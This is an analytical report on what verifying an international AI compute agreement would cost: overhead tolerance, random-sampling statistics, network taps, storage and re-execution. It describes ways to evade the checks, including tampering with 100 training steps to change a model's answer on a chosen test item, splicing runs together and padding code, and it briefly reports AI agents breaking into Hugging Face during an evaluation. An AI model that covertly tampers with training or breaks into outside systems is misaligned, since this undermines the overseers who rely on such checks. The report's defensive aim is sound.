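The compute developers use for their own safety measures offers some indirect evidence of how much overhead they might accept. In early 2025 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for attempts to extract dangerous knowledge. The version it presented as practical to deploy added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer queries. A year later the company reported that a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added only about 1%, partly because a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

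Anthropic was willing to consider an overhead of almost a quarter on part of its computing, and then worked hard to get rid of it. It would probably be less tolerant of a similar overhead from a treaty, because the classifiers protected its own products and did not require it to let a rival state's equipment into its data centres.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

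OpenAI's pledge shows that a developer will announce such a commitment, but it is weaker evidence that one will give up the compute. Even if the company had kept the pledge, the promised amount would soon have been a small share of its compute. With fivefold annual growth, 20% of one year's compute is 4% of the next year's and less than 1% of the year after that. Outsiders also could not measure whether the company was providing the promised compute.

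Some developers accepted training delays in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August on a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

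If a two-week pause had delayed all of OpenAI's work, it would have been equivalent, at fivefold growth, to a permanent verification budget of 6.4%. The true equivalent is lower because OpenAI stopped only part of its training and kept serving customers. OpenAI also chose the terms, and did so after a serious failure. Still, the pauses suggest that a leading developer would sometimes accept a delay of days or weeks for safety.

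### Stakes and balance sheets

People who take the danger of human extinction seriously tend to regard a 10% ceiling on overhead as absurdly low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that tolerating even a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other risks, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. Cankaya aims for less than 10% overhead but agrees that paying huge costs to avoid a catastrophe such as losing control of AI would be sensible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares such costs to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive, and adds that precautions for AI may also take extra time.

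A rough calculation shows how much the acceptable overhead depends on the estimate of risk. Suppose an agreement covers ten companies that each spend $40 billion a year on computing, about Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that the disaster would cost $11 trillion, a tenth of annual world output. The disaster and the number of companies are invented for illustration.

| Verification budget | Cost per year | Fall in the yearly chance of disaster needed to break even |
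|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.4 billion | 0.004 percentage points |
| 1% | $4 billion | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10% | $40 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
| 100% | $400 billion | 3.6 percentage points |

Someone who believes that unregulated development carries a 10% risk of extinction will find even the last row easy to justify, since extinction is far worse than losing a tenth of a year's output. But at an estimated yearly risk of one in a million, removing the whole risk would be worth only $11 million a year, which doesn't justify even the first row. Better engineering won't make people with such different risk estimates agree on the most overhead they would accept.

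The opposing view is that developers and states will resist any cost large enough to show up in their accounts, whatever the stakes. A developer would pay for verification now, while the benefits would be spread across the world, including to its competitors. For Anthropic, a 10% budget would be nearly $4 billion a year, or about 6% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. A company preparing to list its shares would have to explain that to investors. States have also been reluctant to pay. IAEA members recently froze the agency's budget, although nuclear safeguards cost about 0.05% of the sales of the industry they cover.

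The balance-sheet view is the better guide to ordinary times. MIRI researchers concede that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist yet. But the 2026 pauses and the tightening of nuclear safeguards after Iraq both suggest that the view is a poor guide to what happens after a scare. The limit on acceptable overhead probably moves in jumps. If so, a system that costs 1% might be acceptable before any disaster, but one that costs 10% would probably have to wait until governments were frightened.

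### How the ceiling depends on the agreement

States and developers would accept the least verification overhead for a light reporting rule. Existing rules of this kind have almost none, because they rely on self-reporting. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, enforcement depends on what developers say about their own runs. Verified reporting between rivals would warn each side of the other's large runs without limiting them. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap, but still useful when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last.

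The delay formula applies in full under a reporting rule, since the race continues. A leader has more reason to object than a laggard, because warning others reduces the value of its lead. If it expects that lead to become permanent and decisive, it might refuse even free verification. The checks must also be quick, because a system that discovers a run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives information but no warning. Slow checking may therefore not be worth even a small budget.

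How much verification a training cap needs depends heavily on where the parties set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and two of them would regulate runs from 10^25 upwards.

A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

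| Threshold (operations) | Use in the proposals | Time the data centre needs to reach it | Share of its yearly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | prohibition in two | 289 days | 79% |
| 10^25 | prohibition in one, regulation in two | 2.9 days | 0.8% |
| 10^24 | prohibition in one | 7 hours | 0.08% |
| 10^22 | regulation in one | 4 minutes | 0.0008% |

The final column gives the most computing that could go unexplained at the data centre in a year without leaving room for a run of that size. At 10^27, the verifier could rule out a violation at this one site by accounting for little more than a fifth of its computing. At 10^24, it would have to account for all but 0.08%. The real requirement is stricter, because a state could combine unexplained computing from several sites. Parties that want a low cap must therefore be willing to pay for more thorough verification or find cheaper ways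 to rule out large runs. One such way is to limit data flow, as Scher and Thiergart discuss, because the verifier then doesn't need a complete account of what the chips did.

A cap also changes what the overhead displaces. A developer already training at the limit couldn't legally use extra compute to train a larger model, so verification would cost it little besides money. But some caps could make verification cut into research. One proposal that 80,000 Hours lists would require developers to use 80% of their compute for customers, leaving 20% for research and development. If checks took 1% of all compute, developers would lose 5% of their research compute if regulators counted the checks as research, and none if regulators exempted them from the quota.

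States and developers might accept the most overhead under a halt, because verification would add little to what they were already giving up. In Epoch AI's model, a state that idles a one-gigawatt data centre still bears costs of $7.6 billion a year. The hypothetical $170 million verification bill would add about 2% to that. Delay from verification is also a weak objection, because the agreement is meant to delay development. A 10% overhead causes a delay of three weeks at fivefold growth, while even Plan A, which slows development without stopping it, postpones superintelligence by ten years.

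Checking is also cheap on idle chips, because their owner has already paid for them and re-execution adds only electricity and other running expenses. In Epoch AI's model, these come to at most 11 cents for every dollar of normal computing. The 1% checking cluster in the hypothetical budget would then cost about $9 million a year instead of $85 million. The slowdown would cost less than $5 million instead of $43 million, since nobody needs the lost machine time. With equipment and staff unchanged at $44 million, the total would fall from about $170 million to less than $60 million.

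This saving depends on the chips being idle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes preserving access to current AI applications, so owners could move many chips from training to serving paying customers. The verifier would also have to secure the prover's idle chips before trusting their results.

Most of the cost of verifying a halt would be labor. The draft agreement initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and it calls for a search for hidden chips using intelligence agencies, power monitoring and whistleblowers. It also restricts research, and coalition members would verify compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. At $5,000 per person, an invented figure, interviewing 10,000 researchers a year would cost $50 million, almost as much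 as checking the computing at the one-gigawatt site.

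## How random sampling shrinks the bill

A verifier with a 1% budget can't re-run everything a data centre does, but it doesn't need to. If it draws items at random from records that the prover can no longer change, a few thousand checks that find no violations are strong evidence that violations make up at most a tiny share of the work. The statistics are standard, but it is uncertain whether a real data centre would meet the assumptions behind them.

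### Commit first, draw afterwards

The hashes from the network taps commit the prover to its records while the data centre is running. In Cankaya's design, the prover also writes a manifest listing what each stretch of hashes is supposed to represent, such as the answer to a particular customer's request. The verifier draws some hashes at random for re-execution only later. If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate.

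The order matters because a prover that knew the sample in advance could do those items honestly and cheat on the rest. Being able to influence the draw would help it almost as much. Baker and colleagues point out that if the rule is to check every record whose hash falls within a certain range, a prover could make tiny changes to its records until it got the hashes it wanted. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, prevents this by computing the draw from the prover's finished commitments and a public random number that appears only afterwards. This should also reassure a prover that fears espionage, since the verifier can't choose to inspect the most sensitive records.

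### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of the records hide violations. One randomly drawn record is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If every check recognises a violation when it meets one, the chance of finding at least one is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Baker's formula for counting chips is the same relation solved for n, but in that formula p is the desired chance of detection and M/N is the share of chips in violation.

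To find what a clean sample rules out with 95% confidence, set (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true share were higher than this, the verifier would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a violation.

| Checks (n) | A clean sample rules out a share above | Chance of detection if p = 1% | if p = 0.1% | if p = 0.01% |
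|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

Cankaya considers sampling statistically useful once the verifier can afford hundreds to thousands of checks in each audit period.

### Why large fleets are relatively cheap to check

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in either formula. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in the United States as in Denmark, and for the same reason 1,000 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. The assurance the verifier wants therefore determines how much computing the checks take, and that amount becomes a smaller share of the fleet's computing as the fleet grows.

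Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If all requests need similar amounts of compute and the verifier checks 10,000 of them a day at an overhead multiple (k) of 10, the checks use 0.0006% of the fleet's compute. A fleet a hundredth the size needs the same number of checks for the same assurance, which uses 0.06% of its compute.

The sampled share can also be calculated from a fixed budget. If the verifier spends its whole budget (b) on compute for checks, the share is f = b/k. The table shows the results for the same fleet with a 1% budget.

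| Overhead multiple (k) | Sampled share (f) | Requests checked a day | A clean day rules out a violating share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 170 million | 0.0000018% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17 million | 0.000018% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 170,000 | 0.0018% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 170 | 1.8% |

At the low multiples, 1% of compute is enough for far more checks than most rules would need. Even at a multiple of a million, which only very compute-intensive cryptographic proofs would reach, it would cover 62,000 checks a year. If none of them found a violation, that would rule out an average violating share above 0.005%. A fleet a hundredth the size would get fewer than two such checks a day, and a year without a detected violation would rule out only an average share above 0.5%.

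### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation to prevent most of them. A hacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying until something works. A state that wants to cheat while remaining in the agreement can't do this, because a single failure may expose it. Cankaya takes a rule from cryptography for such covert adversaries. They are deterred when

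D × L > G

where D is the chance of detection, L the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating.

A large penalty greatly reduces the number of checks needed to deter cheating. If violations make up 0.01% of records, a 95% chance of detection takes about 30,000 checks. But if the penalty is more than ten times the gain, a 10% chance is enough, which takes about 1,050 checks. Repeating them every month gives a 72% chance of detection over a year. Cheaters can also be caught after they stop, because the verifier can recheck the records, for as long as they exist, with better software developed later.

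Su and colleagues calculated how checks and penalties trade off for a commercial provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer. The provider puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. The researchers measured computing costs by training a small part of a four-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card, then scaled those costs up to a million-step run.

| Audited share of training | Added compute | Deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable |
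|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

The added compute is roughly three times the audited share, so k is about 3. Cutting the audit from 5% to 1% reduces the added compute by nearly four-fifths but requires a deposit almost five times as large.

Their condition for honesty is more detailed than Cankaya's:

(D − e) × (R + L) > S + (1 − D) × V

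Here e is the chance that an audit wrongly rejects honest work, R is the provider's payment, L is the lost deposit, S is the costs saved by cheating, and V is any private benefit from undetected cheating. Wrongful rejections weaken the deterrent because an honest provider may also lose its payment and deposit. If the chance of rejection is 1% for a cheating provider (D) and 0.5% for an honest one (e), cheating adds only half a percentage point to the risk of losing them.

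L and G are much harder to quantify for a state. The penalty would be political, such as sanctions or a rival abandoning its own restraint, and the other side might hesitate to impose it. A government that expected a secret training run to bring lasting military dominance might think the gain worth almost any penalty. Deterrence would then fail at any affordable sampling rate, and the verifier would need a high chance of finding the run early enough to stop it.

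### When the rule sets an absolute limit

A small share of a large fleet can still be a lot of computing. Many proposed rules set an absolute limit, such as 10^25 operations for a training run. Under such a rule, the relative cost of checking no longer falls as the fleet grows.

Suppose a forbidden run takes V chip-hours and the prover hides it among N chip-hours of declared work. The violating share is V/N, so detecting it with 95% confidence takes about 3N/V checks of one chip-hour each. The verifier therefore samples about 3/V of the declared work, and if each check takes k chip-hours of compute, checking uses about 3k/V of the declared compute. These fractions don't depend on the size of the fleet, because doubling the fleet doubles both the declared work and the number of checks.

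The next table applies this to the data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips from the earlier comparison of thresholds.

| Hidden run (operations) | Chip-hours it takes | Checks a year for 95% confidence | Share of compute at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 380 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 3,800 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 380,000 | 0.4% | 43% |

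For large training runs, the cost is still tiny. Faster detection costs more, because if the prover spreads a run evenly over the year, catching it within the first month would take 380 checks a month instead of 380 a year. Only the lowest threshold combined with an expensive method would use up the budget.

Random sampling works less well for rules on how people use a model. Finding no violations in a sample of 10,000 requests rules out a violation rate above 0.03%, but at 17 billion requests a day, 0.03% is about 5 million requests. If the forbidden act is a single request for help with a biological weapon, the chance of drawing it is no higher than the share of requests sampled. Random sampling can discourage a large covert campaign, but it won't reliably find a single terrorist's request.

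### Violations that a random draw can miss

Some training violations are also concentrated in a few places. Su and colleagues tampered with 100 steps of a 10,000-step training run to change a model's answer on one chosen test item. This worked for all ten targets in each of two models, while the models' top-1 accuracy on ordinary tests changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. If those steps fell within one interval and the verifier audited 5% of intervals, it would have only a 5% chance of auditing that interval.

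A prover could also splice together parts of different training runs and present them as one. Every segment would then re-run correctly except the one containing the join, which a random sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend cheap tests on every segment. A verifier should combine these tests with re-execution of a small sample.

Sampling also can't find work that isn't in the records. Even a perfect audit of declared data centres provides no evidence about a secret one, and traffic that bypasses the taps is never sampled. A prover might even hide work when the sampled results are correct. Baker and colleagues describe provers that claim to have run the same job more often than they did, or submit code containing calculations that they never performed. The declared jobs would then have used less compute than claimed, leaving chips free for something else. Looking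 for duplicate jobs and padded code would help, though padded code appears harder to detect.

The formulas also assume that each check works. If a check recognises a violation only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. But if the prover has found a trick that passes every check, more checks won't help. Cankaya notes that a state could rehearse its attacks on a secret replica of the equipment and use only the ones that worked reliably. The money would then be better spent trying to break the system before deployment than on a larger sample.

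### Choosing what to sample

The unit sampled must be small enough to re-run. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 chips, the checking cluster has 1,000 chips, and k is 10. If the developer saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of the partly trained model) once an hour, the smallest piece the verifier can re-run is an hour of training, or 100,000 chip-hours. Each check would occupy the cluster for six weeks. The cluster could complete nine checks in a year, and if all nine were clean, they would rule out only a violating share above 28%.

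With checkpoints every minute, the same cluster could check about 526 pieces a year and rule out a share above 0.6%. It checks 0.1% of the work in both cases, but smaller pieces give more independent samples for the same compute, and therefore much more assurance.

Auditing very small units adds overhead, because the verifier must load a checkpoint and authenticate the records for each one. In Su and colleagues' model, auditing 5% of training raised total compute to 16.5 times that of unverified training when done one step at a time, but to only 1.14 times with intervals of 2,000 steps. The longer intervals also cut the data that the provider had to store about two-thousandfold, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. However, numerical differences that arise without cheating can build up more over longer intervals, so the verifier may have to tolerate larger mismatches.

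Inference is easier to divide into units. Cankaya suggests checking individual forward passes, in which data goes through the model once, instead of whole answers or batches. Whatever the unit, the verifier should select each one with a probability proportional to the compute it used. Otherwise a prover could record a huge job as one item among billions.

### The cost of false alarms

Some honest work will fail its check. Random memory faults would cause few of these failures. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about thirty such errors per billion device-hours. If the verifier checked 10,000 chip-hours a day, errors at that rate would cause less than one mismatch a year. Differences in rounding and software are likely to cause many more. In Su and colleagues' experiments, up to 0.43% of honest training steps fell outside the tightest tolerance, which would mean up to 43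 false alarms in 10,000 checks. After they tripled the tolerance, their attack tests produced no false alarms, but 1.1% of honest intervals still failed when they applied a tolerance calibrated on one dataset to another.

If honest work fails one check in 10,000 and the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day, it can expect one false alarm a day. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification of ambiguous findings and then run a focused investigation, which could include temporarily sampling more. For a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year and normally spends 1% of that on checks, sampling at ten times the usual rate for a week would cost an extra $15 million. If every failed check triggered such a week, the data centre would be under investigation permanently.

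The verifier could instead investigate only when a day has an unusual number of mismatches. If mismatches are independent and average one a day, five or more will occur on the same day only about 1.3 times a year. Investigating those days would cost about $20 million a year, adding 12% to the hypothetical $170 million bill for this data centre.

This leniency slows detection. If 0.03% of the records hide violations, the verifier can expect about four mismatches a day, three of them from violations. The chance of reaching five is 37% on any given day and 96% at least once in a week. If any mismatch counted as proof, the verifier would have the same confidence after one day. A cheater who kept violations well below the honest error rate could remain hidden for much longer, so reducing errors may improve detection more than adding checks.

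Errors can help a dishonest verifier as well as a cheating prover. Cankaya warns that the verifier could use its machines to cause faults on purpose, with each fault leaking one bit of secret information. The parties would therefore have to agree on a fault rate above which they would investigate.

In an agreement with many members, hackers or outside states might cause mismatches too. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) model a defender who can't be sure who attacked and loses something by retaliating against the innocent. In their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, presumably because the defender is more likely to suspect someone else. A single persistent saboteur could therefore make every member of an AI agreement harder to deter.

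## What the cheaper methods cost

Random sampling cuts the number of checks, but the verifier still needs equipment to record the work, storage for the records and machines to re-run the sample. The lowest published estimate for these parts is less than 0.01% of a data centre's cost, and the highest is a slowdown of about 20%. Most of the estimates come from researchers promoting the designs, and they usually cover components but not guards, installation or spares. Nobody has yet priced a complete system in operation.

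### Network taps

Taps cost least at the edge of a data centre, where a few cables carry everything that enters or leaves. Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost $885,000 for a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 Nvidia chips. That is just under 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1, which was about $9.3 billion according to Epoch AI.

The calculation starts with a group of 256 chips answering customers' requests. At speeds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported for its own servers, the group produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Chatbot services often send each token separately, in formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes. The group's outgoing traffic is then

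385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second

Colossus 1 has about 780 such groups, so it would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, which gives 60 terabits a second. A mid-range programmable chip can hash 400 gigabits a second, so the site needs 150 of them at $5,000 each. Each one needs two optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 apiece. The total is

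150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

Without the hundredfold allowance, two programmable chips and four transceivers would be enough and would cost about $12,000, so even a large error in the traffic estimate would hardly matter. But this cost covers only the parts, not the physical security around the cables.

Edge taps delay data briefly so nobody can hide signals in its timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of a 10-millisecond window, while a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token. Customers wait slightly longer, but the chips do as much work as before, so d, the slowdown, is close to zero.

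A breakdown of the taps would cost the owner far more than the parts. Cankaya supposes that a 256-chip group might earn $100,000 a day. At that rate, the owner would lose more than $3 million if the taps cut off all of Colossus 1 for an hour, so it makes sense to buy a complete spare set.

The component prices are fairly reliable, because similar devices already record trades on stock exchanges and sell for less than $10,000 each. The cost of the secure version is less certain, because the gateway exists only as a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes it, estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

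Taps inside the data centre cost more but reveal more. Those on the links to storage record which models and datasets the chips load and when the chips save a checkpoint. Cankaya estimates that these taps add about 0.3% to 0.5% to the site's cost. The listed parts are consistent with this, totalling $35,000 to $60,000 for a 256-chip group that costs about $12 million. An appendix to the same research note gives 0.6% to 0.75%, which is close to the cost if the owner must also replace some transceivers for about $40,000.

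This estimate depends on the storage links being lightly used most of the time. Cankaya assumes that they run at 6% of capacity on average and sizes the taps for twice that. The prover would have to avoid running all the links at full speed at once. This scheduling burden is small, but it should be counted in d.

The links between chips carry too much data to record in full, up to 205 terabits a second for a single group of chips. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre to divert a little of the light, and using an optical switch to pass the signal from one fibre at a time to a programmable chip. This records about 0.01% of the traffic for about $25,000 a group, or 0.2% of the group's cost. Adding taps deeper inside the group can raise this to 1.5%, largely because the short links there often use a type of fibre that is hard to split. Specifying a suitable type when ordering the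 data centre adds about 0.1% to its cost, while replacing the wrong type later adds about 1%. A state that expects to sign an agreement could therefore avoid most of the replacement cost by ordering suitable fibre from the start.

The next table applies these percentages to the $38 billion one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model and uses the same yearly charge of 24 cents per dollar of equipment.

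| Location of taps | Share of site's cost | Purchase price | Yearly charge | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | under 0.01% | under $4 million | under $1 million | hashes of all data entering or leaving |
| Storage links | 0.3–0.5% | $114–190 million | $27–46 million | hashes of the models and data that chips load or save |
| Links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $76–570 million | $18–137 million | a random sample of the numbers that chips exchange |

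The hypothetical $170 million bill included $100 million for taps, sensors and storage, which is ample for taps at the edge but too little for taps on the storage links.

The training time lost to splitters on the chip links could also be worth more than the splitters themselves. Splitters weaken the light, and Cankaya expects even a small loss of light to raise the failure rate measurably across a large fleet. A single broken link can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days. If splitters had added a tenth to that number, and each extra interruption had stopped training for ten minutes, the run would have lost another seven hours, or about 0.5% of its time. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that a modest effect on reliability could cost more than the cheapest chip-link taps.

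Copper links are a bigger gap in the estimates. The newest systems connect dozens of chips within a rack by copper cable, which a passive splitter can't tap. Cankaya describes two alternatives. Both need cooperation from chip or switch makers and at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Cankaya calls them costly but gives no price.

Prices may also rise if many states order at once. The chip-link design uses one optical switch for every 256 chips. Cankaya cites an estimate that the world has computing equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and will have about 100 million by 2027. Covering today's total would take about 59,000 switches, and covering the 2027 total would take about 390,000. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make more than 50,000 a year by 2029. Edge taps need so few parts that supply is no obstacle, and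 Cankaya suggests installing them first.

### Storing the records

The prover must also store the data behind the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a year of outgoing data from 100,000 Nvidia chips would fill about €22.5 million of hard drives. It assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes 200 bytes with its formatting:

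100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes

That takes 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes at €500 each. A site half the size of Colossus 1 would cost about $4.65 billion, so the drives add about half a percent to that cost.

The cost of storage depends heavily on how long the prover must keep the data. If it may delete records after a year, it can reuse the drives, and they account for about 0.5% of the site's yearly cost. If it must keep everything for as long as the agreement lasts, it must buy another €22.5 million of drives every year. That is more than 2% of the site's yearly cost, using the ratio of yearly cost to purchase price in Epoch AI's model.

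Nearly all of this data is formatting. Two bytes are enough to identify a token, which would shrink a year's records to about 13 petabytes and the price of the drives to €225,000. Software could restore the formatting when a challenge arrived, but it would have to reproduce it exactly for the hash to match. The saving also applies mainly to text. In Cankaya's experiments, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per chip-hour as a language model.

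The €22.5 million figure is based on a deliberately high estimate of the volume of data, but it omits the servers that hold the drives, their electricity and any backup. A prover would certainly want a backup, since a failed drive could leave it unable to answer a challenge. One full copy would double the number of drives.

The verifier has to store the hashes. One hash per token would take 200 petabytes a year, or about €3.6 million of drives at the same price. Hashing more data together saves space but makes each check larger. A single hash for a month of traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would require re-running the whole month.

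Records of training consist mostly of checkpoints. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. Saving them every minute of a 60-day run would produce 116 petabytes and require about €2 million of drives. The verifier may also need the optimizer state, extra numbers that the training software uses to calculate its next adjustment, which could make the total several times larger. The frequent checkpoints that make sampling more informative still appear affordable to store, though saving them without interrupting the run may be harder.

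### Re-running inference exactly

Re-running a piece of work on the same type of chip with the same software takes about as much compute as the original run, so the overhead multiple k is close to 1 for each party that re-runs it. Making the results match exactly can add much more overhead than the re-run itself, because it may slow down all of the prover's work, not just the sample.

The difficulty comes from batching. A chip usually processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

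One solution is to write software that always adds in the same order. According to Cankaya, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 and lost about 20% of its throughput, the amount of work done per second. DeepSeek reported only minimal overhead for similar software written for its V4 models in 2026. Both results are for the companies' own software, and the gap between them suggests that careful engineering can avoid most of the slowdown. If a prover lost 20% of throughput at a one-gigawatt data centre that only serves customers, the loss would cost about $1.7 billion a year, ten times the hypothetical verification bill.

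To avoid the slower settings, Cankaya proposes recording the batch size, which is one whole number for each forward pass. In tests with two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the chip model, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same.

The exceptions were some models with heavily compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. In one case, a different routine for unpacking the weights fixed the problem. A prover would have to give up a few pieces of software, but most of its inference could run as before. This result was measured, but only on Nvidia chips and at a much smaller scale than a commercial service.

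The method moves some of the cost to the checking cluster, which needs every chip model the prover uses. The cluster also has to keep old chips for as long as the verifier may challenge old records.

Cankaya's emulator of Nvidia chips, tested on a small language model, runs on ordinary server processors and could replace some of those chips. For a daily sample of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens, checking a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take

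2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

Three high-end server processors could do that many operations in a day at 60% of their top speed. Copying the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much work, so the verifier would need about 30.

Cankaya's heavier case has 32,000 requests a day of 100,000 tokens each. The paper's figure of 275 processors, before the tenfold increase, appears to assume that they run at top speed. At 60% of top speed, the number would be about 460, or 4,600 with the increase. At an assumed price of $12,000 per processor, the bill ranges from $360,000 to $55 million, not counting the servers around the processors.

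Emulation is still an expensive way to check a single piece of work. Matching the useful speed of one H100 would take about 250 of these processors, which would cost $3 million at the assumed price. Colossus 1 cost about $46,500 per chip, so k would be above 60 in money terms. Emulation is affordable for small samples and for chips that the verifier can't get, but matching hardware is much better for large samples.

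### Re-running training

Exact re-runs of training are harder because some common training software adds numbers in an order that can vary unpredictably between runs. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that some frontier developers already prefer them because they make faults easier to trace. The experiments did not cover training, so there is no comparable measurement of its cost.

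Su and colleagues accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. Their costs for a million-step run depend heavily on the number of steps between saved checkpoints.

| Steps per interval | Added compute when auditing 1% | Added compute when auditing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 721% | 1,547% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 15.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 14.3% |

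With one-step intervals, most of the compute added by a 1% audit goes to the prover's record-keeping. Based on the published totals, the run takes about 33 hours without verification. Committing to a record of every step would add about 168 hours, and the re-runs would add 67. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the commitments take only a few minutes, so nearly all of the added compute goes to re-runs.

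These totals cover a committee of five verifiers who each re-run the same intervals. Two rival states that trusted only their own machines would need fewer copies and might pay less. But the totals exclude calibration, in which a developer or tester runs honest training on several types of chip (Su and colleagues used ten) to measure how much the results normally differ. Calibration is a one-off cost for each setup, but a frontier developer changes its models and software often and might have to repeat it.

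Sampling also reduces the compute needed to compare results. Comparing all 25 million trained parameters took 7.3 seconds per checked step, while comparing a random 200,000 took 0.035 seconds and gave almost the same result. Another approach to exact re-runs, which records how the original chips rounded their results, would have had 4.75 times the verification overhead and needed more than a thousand times the storage.

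These figures are more reliable than most verification estimates because they come from measurements of real computations. But the test used a single consumer graphics card, while a frontier run spreads each step over thousands of chips. The verifier would first have to rearrange that work to fit a much smaller cluster, which is likely to increase k, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Limits on links between racks

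Limiting the traffic between groups of chips prevents them from training a large model together but still lets them answer requests. This is cheaper than re-running work and needs no record of the work's content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a software version would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no capital spending.

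The method works because training requires copies of a model to exchange their updates constantly. For a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate this traffic at about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering requests needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. In their tests on two servers with two chips each, training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while ordinary text requests moved only about 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second easily separated the two.

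The same limit would badly disrupt some normal work. At 1 megabyte a second, loading R1's weights onto a group of chips would take more than two weeks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing short bursts, or sending models through a server that the verifier trusts, which adds equipment and delay. In another of their tests, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a busier image service might need a higher limit. They give no figure for how much a well-chosen limit would slow inference.

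The estimate of a few person-weeks covers only a version in which the prover's own computers measure and report the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the result trivially easy to fake. An agreement between rivals would need a secure version, with separate hardware on every link between groups. Amodo, an engineering firm, has built a prototype that sets limits with dedicated network processors, but its cost at data-centre scale is unknown.

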